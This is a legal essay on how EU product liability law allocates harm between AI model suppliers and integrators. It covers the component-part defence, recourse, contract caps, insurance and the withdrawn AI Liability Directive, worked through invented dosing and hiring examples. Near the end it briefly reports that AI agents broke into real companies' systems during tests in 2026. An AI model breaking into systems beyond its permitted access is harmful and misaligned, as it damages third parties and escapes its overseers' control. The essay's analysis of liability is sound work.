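Suppose the integrator launches a redesigned assistant in September 2028, so the high-risk duties apply. The supplier states in its documentation that the model takes a figure from the wrong row of a table once in 10,000 answers when it reads up to 20 pages, and once in 50 when it reads more than 100. The integrator's software still attaches 150 pages of leaflets to every question. The model takes a figure from the wrong row, and a patient takes an overdose.

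The integrator knew of the risk and did nothing to reduce it, which breaches Article 9. The assistant is probably also less accurate than Article 15 requires. The patient can rely on the presumption against the integrator without having to explain how the model reads tables.

The supplier has a good defence because it documented the weakness precisely enough for an engineer to avoid it, and the integrator could have sent only the relevant leaflet. The defence would be in doubt only if comparable models read 150 pages much more reliably.

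### A limit that nobody documented

Suppose the documentation gives the maximum input as 1,000 pages, as Annex XII requires, but does not mention that accuracy falls at much shorter lengths, even though the supplier's internal tests had revealed the problem. An integrator that sends 150 pages would reasonably think it was well within the limit.

The supplier has probably breached Article 53, since the integrator did not get a good understanding of the model's limitations. More importantly, the patient can argue that the model was defective because it lacked a necessary warning. The defence then fails on a strict reading of Article 11(1)(f), because the supplier's omission contributed to the danger.

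The integrator is also liable and may have breached the AI Act. At an error rate of one in 50, a test with 300 realistic questions would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing at least one wrong dose. The supplier's defence does not cover the integrator's failure to run such a test. It refers to the assistant's design and the integrator's instructions, and the design looked safe on the information the supplier had provided.

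Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, widen the existing information gap between model suppliers and the firms that build on their models. An assistant that ordered laboratory tests and adjusted doses on its own for weeks could fail in ways the supplier had never tested.

A supplier that has not tested its model on long inputs has no known failure to report. Article 25(2) requires information only about *known* limitations, which gives the original provider of a system a reason not to look for more. Article 53 does not contain the word "known", so a model supplier cannot assume that ignorance excuses it. Ignorance does not help against the patient's claim under the 2024 Directive either.

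## Who pays when the defence succeeds, and when it fails?

The component-part defence matters most to the patient when the integrator cannot pay in full. Suppose the overdose causes 600,000 euros of damage, mainly long-term care and lost income, and the integrator can pay only 100,000. These amounts, like the others in the dosing example, are invented.

If the defence fails, the supplier and the integrator are jointly and severally liable under Article 12(1) of the 2024 Product Liability Directive. The patient can then claim the whole sum from the supplier, which can seek recourse from the integrator. If the defence succeeds, the patient can claim only from the integrator.

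| | Supplier bears | Integrator bears | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator can pay 100,000, defence fails | 500,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Integrator can pay 100,000, defence succeeds | 0 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Integrator can pay everything, defence fails | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Integrator can pay everything, defence succeeds | 0 | 600,000 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the two firms caused the damage equally. In the first two rows, the integrator loses the same amount whether or not the defence succeeds, so the patient loses the 500,000 euros that the supplier saves. The defence shifts the loss between the two firms without affecting the patient only if the integrator has enough money to pay the full damages.

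A health insurer may bear part of the patient's loss. Article 5(2) allows anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights by law or contract to claim compensation, so an insurer that paid for the hospital stay could sue the supplier for that cost. If the defence succeeds, the insurer, like the patient, can claim only from the integrator, and the two may compete for the same 100,000 euros.

### Recourse between the two firms

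Article 14 leaves the details of recourse to national law. Under section 15 of the German federal government's bill, each firm's share depends on the circumstances, especially how far it caused the damage. According to the notes to the bill, this places the final cost on the manufacturer best able to avoid defects.

One firm may cause a defect that another could more easily have avoided. If the model misreads a table and a simple calculator in the assistant would have caught the error, the mistake came from the model, but the integrator could have prevented the injury more easily. A German court could weigh both facts and could even make one firm bear the entire loss.

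The exact shares hardly matter if the integrator has little money. In the Shapley calculation for the invented replays, the fine-tuning accounted for slightly more than half of the extra errors. On that basis the integrator would owe the supplier about 308,000 euros, but it could pay only 100,000. The supplier bears 500,000 euros whenever the integrator's share is one-sixth or more.

The German bill also keeps the Civil Code's rule that when one joint debtor cannot pay, the others cover the shortfall. Suppose a third firm had fine-tuned the model before the integrator bought it, and the court divided the loss equally, at 200,000 euros each. If the integrator can pay only 100,000, the supplier and the third firm have to pay 250,000 each.

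If the supplier's defence succeeds, an integrator that has paid the patient has no recourse against the supplier under Article 14, because the article allows recourse only against firms that are themselves liable. The defence can therefore matter even if the patient never sues the supplier. The supplier may raise it for the first time when the integrator demands a contribution, by arguing that the assistant's design was to blame.

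It is unclear whether, in such a dispute, the integrator could use the patient's advantages, such as disclosure under Article 9 and the presumptions in Article 10. Under section 426(2) of the German Civil Code, the patient's claim passes to the firm that paid, to the extent that this firm can demand a contribution. The integrator could therefore argue that it counts under Article 5(2) as someone who has taken over the patient's rights. The supplier would answer that these rules exist because injured people know little about how products work, which is hardly true of a company that built the product. The supplier's argument fits the purpose of the rules better, although the integrator's fits the text.

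### Is the integrator a third party?

Under Article 13(1), a contribution by a third party, such as a hacker, does not reduce a firm's liability. The integrator is probably not a third party in this sense, because Recital 55 describes the rule as concerning people "other than a potentially liable economic operator", and the integrator is clearly such an operator. But the patient does not need Article 13(1) against the supplier, because joint and several liability already prevents a liable supplier from deducting the integrator's share.

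This reading also avoids a conflict with the component-part defence. If the integrator were a third party, the patient could argue that the integrator's design decisions can never release the supplier from liability, which would leave Article 11(1)(f) with little effect. According to the German notes, the third-party rule does not apply to recourse, so the supplier can still rely on the integrator's mistakes when the two firms divide the compensation between them.

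The answer might be different if a volunteer publishes a free, non-commercial open-source dosing app that uses a commercial supplier's model. The volunteer is not liable under the 2024 Directive and so appears to be a third party. If the patient can show that the model was itself a defective product, the volunteer's poor instructions would not reduce the supplier's liability.

Under Article 13(2), a court can reduce the claim if the patient was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update that would have corrected the dose. If the court deducted 20%, the two firms would owe 480,000 euros. The integrator would still pay 100,000 euros, so only the supplier would pay less.

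### Can a large supplier obtain a waiver?

Article 15 prevents firms from limiting their liability to the patient by contract, but it does not stop them agreeing how to divide the cost between themselves. Article 12(2) expressly covers one such agreement. A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product has no recourse against that company if the manufacturer waived that right by contract and the software company was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. The software company must count its partner and linked companies too, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large group does not qualify.

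The legislators wanted to support innovation by small software firms that supply larger manufacturers. But with foundation models, a very large company often makes the component and a small one builds the product. Article 12(2) does not protect a small integrator from a large supplier's recourse.

A large supplier can probably still obtain a waiver of recourse. The German government left Article 12(2) out of its bill because it considers the provision a mere clarification. In its view, any firm is already free to give up a recourse claim as long as this does not harm the injured person. The opposing argument is that the size limit in Article 12(2) would be pointless if firms of any size could agree to a waiver, so the legislators must have meant to deny large suppliers this protection.

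The German view fits the rest of the Directive better. Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, and Article 15 protects only the injured person. Recital 54 justifies the waiver on the basis that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable for its components anyway, which is true whatever the size of the component's maker. A waiver that favours a large supplier may still be open to challenge under national rules on unfair contract terms. German courts review standard terms even between businesses, so a small integrator that had to accept a waiver without negotiation could ask a court to strike it out.

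### What suppliers' contracts provide

Suppliers do not need an explicit waiver if their contracts limit what the integrator can recover. The relevant clauses are liability caps, which set the most that one party can owe the other, and indemnities, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit expressly covers strict product liability, as far as the law permits. European customers contract with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, and an arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes. Anthropic must indemnify customers only against claims that their authorised use of its services, or the resulting output, infringes intellectual property. Customers must indemnify Anthropic against claims related to their inputs or to use that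 breaches Anthropic's policies. The liability limit does not apply to either indemnity.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 had a similar cap, based on what the customer had paid in the 12 months before the event. The cap did not apply to either party's indemnities or to its liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. But the customer's indemnity was broader than under Anthropic's terms, because it covered any third-party claim related to the customer's applications. OpenAI's own indemnity also concerned intellectual property, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend it to infringement claims over the model's output. The current agreement dates from 1 January 2026 and still has a 12-month cap, according to the summary in *OpenAI Business Terms*, an entry in ConductAtlas' online archive of company terms.

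Open-weight models often come with a standard software licence. The French supplier Mistral AI has released several models under the Apache Licence 2.0, which provides the software "as is" and excludes liability for damages unless the law requires otherwise. An integrator that downloads such a model for free may have no recourse against the supplier.

Suppose the integrator, unlike in the main example, can afford to compensate the patient in full and pays 600,000 euros. A court would normally make the supplier contribute half, or 300,000 euros. If the integrator has paid the supplier 40,000 euros in fees over the past year, a cap like Anthropic's would limit that contribution to 40,000 euros.

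A mutual cap can also hurt the supplier. If the patient sues the supplier first, the supplier pays 600,000 euros and wants 300,000 back, but the cap may limit the integrator's contribution to 40,000. The final division would then depend on which firm the patient sued. The supplier could avoid this result if one of the integrator's indemnities applied. It could argue that the indemnity for claims "related to" the integrator's inputs covers every wrong answer, since every answer is a response to an input. That reading would make the separate indemnity for policy breaches almost superfluous, so an arbitrator may well confine the clause to claims about the inputs, such as one alleging that the integrator had no right to copy a leaflet.

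The indemnity in OpenAI's 2025 agreement was clearer. It covered customer applications, which include a dosing assistant, and made no exception for injuries caused by the model. Read literally, it required the integrator to reimburse the supplier for the entire 600,000 euros even if a defect in the model was the only cause. This goes further than a waiver, which only stops the integrator from claiming money from the supplier.

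The wording of the caps also differs. Anthropic's cap covers damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, whatever the legal basis. OpenAI's 2025 cap covered liability "under the Agreement", so an integrator could argue that its recourse claim falls outside the cap because it arises under national law. An integrator that pays the patient takes over the patient's claim, and might use it to try to escape Anthropic's cap, since the German bill protects the injured person's legal successors against contractual limits. But the claim passes to the integrator only as far as the integrator can demand a contribution, so a valid cap would limit that claim too.

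Customers can get better terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement approved for US government buyers in April 2026 does not require the customer to indemnify OpenAI, and its liability cap does not apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. These terms partly reflect bargaining power, but federal law also generally prevents US agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. A small European integrator that accepts standard terms online cannot rely on such a rule.

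These clauses give the supplier in the original example little protection, because an indemnity from a firm that can pay only 100,000 euros is worth at most that amount.

### Could insurance fill the gap?

The 2024 Directive does not require manufacturers to carry product liability insurance. It only requires the European Commission to report on the availability of such insurance by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that.

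Article 10(16) of the Medical Device Regulation requires the dosing assistant's manufacturer to have sufficient financial coverage for its potential product liability. The provision refers to the 1985 Directive, but Article 21 of the 2024 Directive makes such references apply to the new directive. The coverage does not have to be insurance, and the manufacturer may adjust it to the device's risk class and the size of the company. A small integrator may therefore comply and still be unable to pay for a serious injury.

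If the integrator had insurance for the missing 500,000 euros, the patient would receive full compensation whether or not the supplier's defence succeeded. The defence would then determine how much the supplier must contribute to the insurer's costs. Once an insurer has paid, it normally takes over the integrator's recourse claim with all its contractual limits, so it has good reason to ask about the supplier's terms before setting a premium.

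Compensation for road accidents already works in a similar way. The German government expects motor insurers to keep compensating people injured by self-driving cars and then to seek reimbursement from the carmaker or the provider of a connected service. The victim does not have to wait for these companies to settle which part failed. A patient injured by a dosing assistant has no comparable insurer to cover lost income or pain and suffering.

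A supplier worried about paying for its customers' mistakes could require them to have insurance before they use its model in medicine. This would also help patients if the supplier checks the policy and the insurer does not exclude harm caused by AI.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study liability usually ask which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) made this approach influential, and the German bill explains recourse in a similar way. For many foundation model errors, the integrator could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because it knows the medicines and can check the dose before the patient sees it.

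Suppose that, without an independent dose check, the assistant has a 10% chance each year of causing one injury that costs 600,000 euros, an expected loss of 60,000 euros a year. The integrator could remove the danger by adding the check for 20,000 euros a year, while the supplier would have to spend 40,000 on improving the model. An integrator that can pay for the whole injury will buy the check, because it costs less than the expected loss. The defence works well here because it places the cost on the firm that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

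The result changes if the integrator can pay only 100,000 euros. Its expected payment is then 10,000 euros a year, so it saves money by skipping the check. Steven Shavell described this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause takes too little care, engages in too much risky activity and has less reason to buy insurance. If the supplier's defence succeeds, the supplier has no financial reason to act either, so neither firm pays for the check, even though it costs 20,000 euros and would avoid a loss of 60,000.

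If the defence fails, the supplier expects to lose 50,000 euros a year, so spending 40,000 to improve the model would be worthwhile. Paying the integrator to install the check would be cheaper. The check costs the integrator 20,000 euros and saves it 10,000, so a discount of slightly more than 10,000 would be enough. The supplier could also refuse to serve medical firms that have no check. Both measures require the supplier to know what its customers are doing, which is realistic for a hosted model but hardly possible for weights that anyone can download.

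There is an economic case for the defence if the integrator has enough money or insurance to pay damages, and a case against it if the integrator does not and the supplier can supervise the integrator. Article 11(1)(f) does not make this distinction, so a court applying the defence considers where the danger came from, whether or not the integrator can pay.

There are also good economic arguments against making the supplier pay when the integrator cannot. A supplier that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones will raise its prices for all of them, or stop serving small medical firms. Founders would have a reason to put each risky product into a separate company with little money, because the supplier would compensate anyone the product injured.

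Dividing the loss between two solvent firms can also weaken their incentives. If each bears half, each expects to lose 30,000 euros a year. If the check cost 35,000 euros instead of 20,000, neither firm would pay for it alone, although it would prevent a loss of 60,000. An all-or-nothing defence does not have this problem. A court could achieve the same result without the defence by making the integrator bear the whole loss in recourse, but only if the integrator can pay and the contract does not prevent it.

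*Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990), by Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz, compares joint and several liability with a rule under which each firm pays only its own share. It finds that neither rule always deters harm better when some of the firms may be insolvent.

Such calculations assume that firms know the probability of an injury, that each precaution has a known effect, and that courts identify the cause correctly. These assumptions are doubtful for foundation models. The effect of an integrator's fine-tuning may depend on the supplier's model, so the value of one firm's precautions depends on what the other has done. The example also assumes that the firms can bargain over a discount, but a small integrator that accepts a supplier's standard terms probably never negotiates one.

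## Which harms does the Directive leave out, and what could fill the gap?

A supplier needs the component-part defence only if somebody has suffered damage that the 2024 Directive covers. Many uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk cause no such damage. Under recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not "by themselves" trigger liability, but these are the typical harms of AI systems that sort job applications, score borrowers or check claims for public benefits.

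Suppose a second integrator builds a hiring assistant on the same model as the dosing assistant. An employer uses it to score 400 applications from 1 to 10, and a recruiter reads only the 20 with the highest scores. The model marks applicants down for a career break to raise children, a penalty that affects far more women than men. One woman scores 4, so nobody reads her application. She stays unemployed for another eight months and loses 28,000 euros in wages.

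The injured patient can recover lost wages because they result from bodily injury, but the applicant's lost wages are pure economic loss. This is a loss of money without injury to a person or damage to property. The Directive therefore gives her no claim against the integrator or the supplier, even if the model alone caused the low score.

The words "by themselves" leave room for a narrow set of claims. If the rejection leads to medically diagnosed depression that could require therapy, the applicant may have suffered a personal injury. She would still have to persuade the court that an unfair hiring tool lacks the *safety* that the public is entitled to expect, which would be difficult. Even then, she could claim only losses resulting from the illness, such as the cost of therapy, and not the salary of the job she didn't get. The supplier could also raise the component-part defence against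 such a claim.

### High-risk uses and the damage they can cause

The AI Act's high-risk list includes both kinds of use:

| High-risk use | Typical harm | Can it cause damage that the 2024 Directive covers? |
|---|---|---|
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Injury, damaged property | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, water, gas and electricity | Injury, damaged property | Yes |
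| Emergency calls and triage | Injury or death because help comes late | Yes |
| Public benefits and services | Lost income | Sometimes, for example if an authority wrongly refuses medical care |
| Law enforcement | Wrongful suspicion or arrest | Sometimes, for example if the system rates a threatened person as safe |
| Hiring and managing workers | Discrimination, lost income | Rarely, for example if the system gives an exhausted driver another shift |
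| Credit scoring, life and health insurance | Refusal or a higher price | Rarely |
| Education | A lost place or a wrong grade | Rarely |
| Biometrics | Loss of privacy, mistaken identity | Rarely |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Refused entry or protection | Rarely |
| Courts and elections | An unfair judgment, a manipulated vote | Hardly ever |

Only the first three rows regularly put people's bodies or property at risk. The Directive's list of damage does not include loss of liberty. If the police hold the wrong man for two nights because of a face recognition system, he has no claim under the Directive unless the arrest also injures him or makes him ill.

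Businesses have no claim under the Directive either, whatever damage they suffer. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which models the market for expert services, therefore treats dealings between companies as a matter for national contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs).

One reason for leaving these harms out is that the Directive's test, whether a product is safe, is poorly suited to deciding whether an employer ranked two people fairly or a bank was right to refuse a loan. Other laws have tests for those questions, but they were mostly written to regulate the employer or the bank, not the company that trained the model.

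### What can the rejected applicant claim instead?

The Directive does not affect claims under other laws (recitals 9 and 24). The most promising is a claim against the employer under EU equality law. A hiring criterion that looks neutral can be indirect discrimination if it puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. The applicant has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none.

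Even those first facts are hard to obtain. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may take an employer's refusal to give any information into account as a sign of discrimination. Compensation may also be small. In Germany, an applicant who would not have been hired anyway can receive at most three months' salary for non-material harm.

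These rules do not normally apply to the model supplier, because it is not the employer. The applicant has no contract with the supplier either. The employer may have a contractual claim against the integrator, and the integrator against the supplier, but the usual liability caps limit how much each can recover.

Data protection law can reach further. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to compensation for material and non-material damage caused by a breach of the regulation. They can claim it from the controller, which decides why and how to use their data, or from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The applicant could argue that the employer rejected her by a purely automated decision, which Article 22 allows only under certain conditions. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit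 score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the hiring assistant's score could be the decision, since nobody looked at applications with low scores.

The supplier's liability under the GDPR depends on how it delivers the model. If the integrator runs a downloaded copy, the supplier never handles the application and is neither controller nor processor for it. If the supplier hosts the model, it is probably a processor, which is liable only if it breaches the GDPR's duties for processors or departs from the controller's lawful instructions. The supplier may do neither even when the model produces a biased score. Article 82(3) also exempts a firm that proves it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. This exemption is the nearest equivalent to the component-part defence in this area of law, but it is harder to satisfy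 because even a small share of the responsibility defeats it.

### Proving fault against the supplier

The applicant's last option is a fault-based claim under national law. Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the EU has not harmonised this area for AI, so the result depends on the country. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and that damage can include purely financial loss. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects only certain interests, such as life, health, freedom and property, so lost wages alone are not enough. A German applicant would have to argue that the supplier violated her general right of personality or broke a law meant to protect her. The AI Act's rules on biased training data might count as such a law, but they bind the integrator and do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

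If national law recognises her loss, she has to prove three further things against the supplier:

- The supplier was careless, for example because it advertised the model for recruitment without testing whether career breaks lower the scores.
- This carelessness lowered her own score. An expert could test this by rerunning her application with and without the career break.
- She would have got the job, or at least had a real chance of it, with a fair score.

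A supplier cannot necessarily excuse itself by saying that no competitor runs such tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver, although few tugs had one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. That case does not bind European courts, but a few thousand test applications also cost little compared with the harm that a biased model can do across many employers.

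The component-part defence does not apply to these claims, because Article 11 only exempts firms from liability under the Directive. The supplier can still use the same facts. If the integrator instructed the model to penalise every gap in a CV, the supplier will argue that it was not careless and that the instructions caused the low score. The applicant then has to prove the opposite, and her claim fails if nobody can find out why she scored 4. Under Article 11(1)(f), by contrast, the supplier has to prove where the defect came from to use the defence. Suppliers therefore lose little when the defence is unavailable, since fault-based law already puts most of the burden of proof on the claimant.

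Even if the supplier proves the component-part defence, the injured patient can still bring a fault-based claim, arguing that the supplier carelessly went on serving an integrator whose dangerous design it knew about.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It proposed the new product liability rules the same day. The AI Liability Directive was to cover any type of damage and any type of victim, as far as national law provided compensation. The Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gave AI recruitment services as an example of where victims would get better access to evidence.

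The proposal contained two main tools, and both remained in the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a version updated to match the final AI Act. The first was disclosure under Article 3, which meant a court could order a firm to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. A claimant could seek this order even before suing, if the firm had refused a request for the evidence and the claim was plausible. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

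The second tool was a presumption of causality in Article 4. Courts would presume that the defendant's fault had influenced the AI system's output if three conditions were met:

- The claimant proved the fault, or the court presumed it because the defendant had withheld evidence. The breached duty had to be directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
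- The claimant proved that the output had led to the damage.

If the hiring assistant's integrator had fine-tuned the model on ten years of biased hiring decisions, the applicant could have demanded the records of that training. If the records had shown a breach of the AI Act's data rules, the court would probably have presumed that the biased data lowered her score, though the defendant could have rebutted that presumption. She would still have had to prove that she didn't get the job because of the low score.

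Recital 15 of the 2022 proposal would have excluded many hiring cases. Under it, there was no need to cover damage caused by a human decision if the AI system had only supplied information or advice. The applicant with a score of 4 would have qualified because no human assessed her, but someone on the shortlist of 20 might not have if the recruiter turned them down after glancing at the score.

The proposal may not have helped much against a model supplier. According to its explanatory memorandum, claimants could request evidence from the provider of an AI system, from others with that provider's duties, or from the firm using the system. A company that supplies only a model is none of these. But the proposal borrowed the AI Act's definition of "provider", which also includes developers of general-purpose models, so a claimant could have argued that a supplier with relevant evidence had to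 disclose it.

The presumption of causality was even less suited to claims against model suppliers. For providers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches could trigger it, such as poor training data, a lack of human oversight or insufficient accuracy. Those duties fall on the integrator, so a claimant would have needed some other duty of care that bound the supplier and was directly intended to prevent discrimination.

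### Why the Commission withdrew it

Work on the proposal stopped while the EU negotiated the AI Act. It had barely resumed when the Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the text. The Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement" and promised to assess whether to table another proposal or choose another approach, as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP) in charge of the file, called the planned withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025).

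The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects already looked unpromising before the summit. The Commission's wider drive to simplify EU law is at least as good an explanation.

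Parliament was divided on the proposal. In May 2025, its internal market committee rejected it by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The draft opinion argued that the EU should first see the effects of the new rules in the AI Act and the 2024 Directive. It also criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical scenarios instead of real-world data, as BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* reported.

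The second criticism is fairer than the first. The Commission had predicted that its proposal would add between 500 million and 1.1 billion euros to the value of the EU's AI market, a figure based on estimates about an untested law. But waiting to see how the 2024 Directive works will not help the rejected applicant, because the Directive excludes her loss.

Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, asked the Commission for an updated proposal instead, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*, but they did not get one. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, and on 3 December Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reported.

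The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive at least left the patchwork of national liability rules in place, and may have made it worse. The Commission had justified the proposal partly because companies would otherwise face 27 different national regimes. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that some in industry hoped the withdrawal would "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation".

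### The debate of autumn 2026

The subject came up again after several AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 22 October, the European Parliament debated global AI rules, and much of the argument was about liability.

Socialists and Greens wanted new legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in someone's house, and that AI companies should answer for their products like any other manufacturer. She wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

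Benifei argues that the AI Act punishes companies without compensating their victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system decides on its own. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) summarises both the debate and the interview in which he made this argument.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, argued that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She added that Europe can shape global rules only if it also leads in developing AI, and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal on different grounds, saying that the Commission had supported the withdrawn directive but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also said that the AI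 Act and the 2024 Directive cover certain aspects of liability.

According to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, but in the October debate he proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory testing, incident reports and liability requirements. His adviser Kai Zenner had answered the competitiveness argument a year earlier. In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025), he explained that European AI might be slower than AI from other regions, but that trust in it was supposed to create demand. In a 2020 survey that the Commission cited, 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle, which gives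 his argument some support.

The 2024 Directive already covers a phone charger that explodes, so Van Sparrentak's example is not the best illustration of the gap. The Directive would also cover an AI system that burned down a house, but it does not cover the rejected job applicant. It also leaves out the break-ins during testing, both because the victims were companies and because a developer can avoid liability by proving that it had not yet placed the model on the market. Kokalari's reply has a similar weakness, because even a full rulebook of duties and fines would not compensate the applicant for lost wages.

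Parliament cannot propose an EU law itself and can only ask the Commission to do so. On 12 November 2026, it adopted a resolution on AI in public administration and democratic processes by 405 votes to 133, according to *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Such resolutions do not give anyone a right to compensation.

### Which proposals would change the supplier's position?

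Reviving the 2022 proposal would not change the component-part defence, because the proposal concerned only fault-based claims and expressly preserved injured people's rights under product liability law. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, a September 2024 study by Parliament's research service proposed extending the rules to general-purpose AI and to software generally, ideally through a regulation on software liability. That would settle the doubt about whether claimants can demand evidence from model suppliers. It would help the applicant more than the patient, who can already obtain evidence from a supplier by suing it under the 2024 Directive.

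A second group of proposals would introduce strict liability. In 2020, Parliament asked for it to apply to the operators of high-risk AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, also recommended it for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, the study found both the 2024 Directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for the risks of such systems.

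With a single responsible operator, the claimant would not have to find out which firm caused the defect. If that operator were the integrator or the employer, most claims would no longer reach the model supplier directly. The firms would instead argue about the assistant's design in their recourse dispute. A patient would be no better off if the operator had no money or insurance. Unless the new law replaced the 2024 Directive for these systems, the patient could still sue the supplier under the old rules, and the supplier could still use the defence.

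Strict liability for the suppliers of general-purpose models would change their position most, but how much depends on what triggers it. If a supplier were liable only for defects in its model, it could still avoid paying for an overdose caused by the integrator's outdated drug table, so the defence would survive in substance. If the supplier were liable for any harm caused by a product that contains its model, it would have to pay for that overdose too, and would in effect insure all its customers.

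Either version would have to list the harms it covers. If it copied the Directive's list, the rejected applicant would still get no compensation. Parliament's 2020 draft was broader because it included serious immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss.

Van Sparrentak proposes a liability act for testing and development, which would apply to suppliers before any integrator is involved. Suppliers could not use a component-part defence, because there would be no finished product whose design they could blame. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a related liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. If that framework also covered attacks by a customer's agent, legislators would have to decide whether the supplier may blame the way the customer built the agent.

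Member states could act without waiting for the Commission. Article 3 of the 2024 Directive does not appear to stop them from making model suppliers strictly liable for discrimination or pure economic loss, since the Directive does not cover those harms. They have less freedom over the harms it does cover, because Article 3 prevents them from abolishing the component-part defence for the injured patient's claim.
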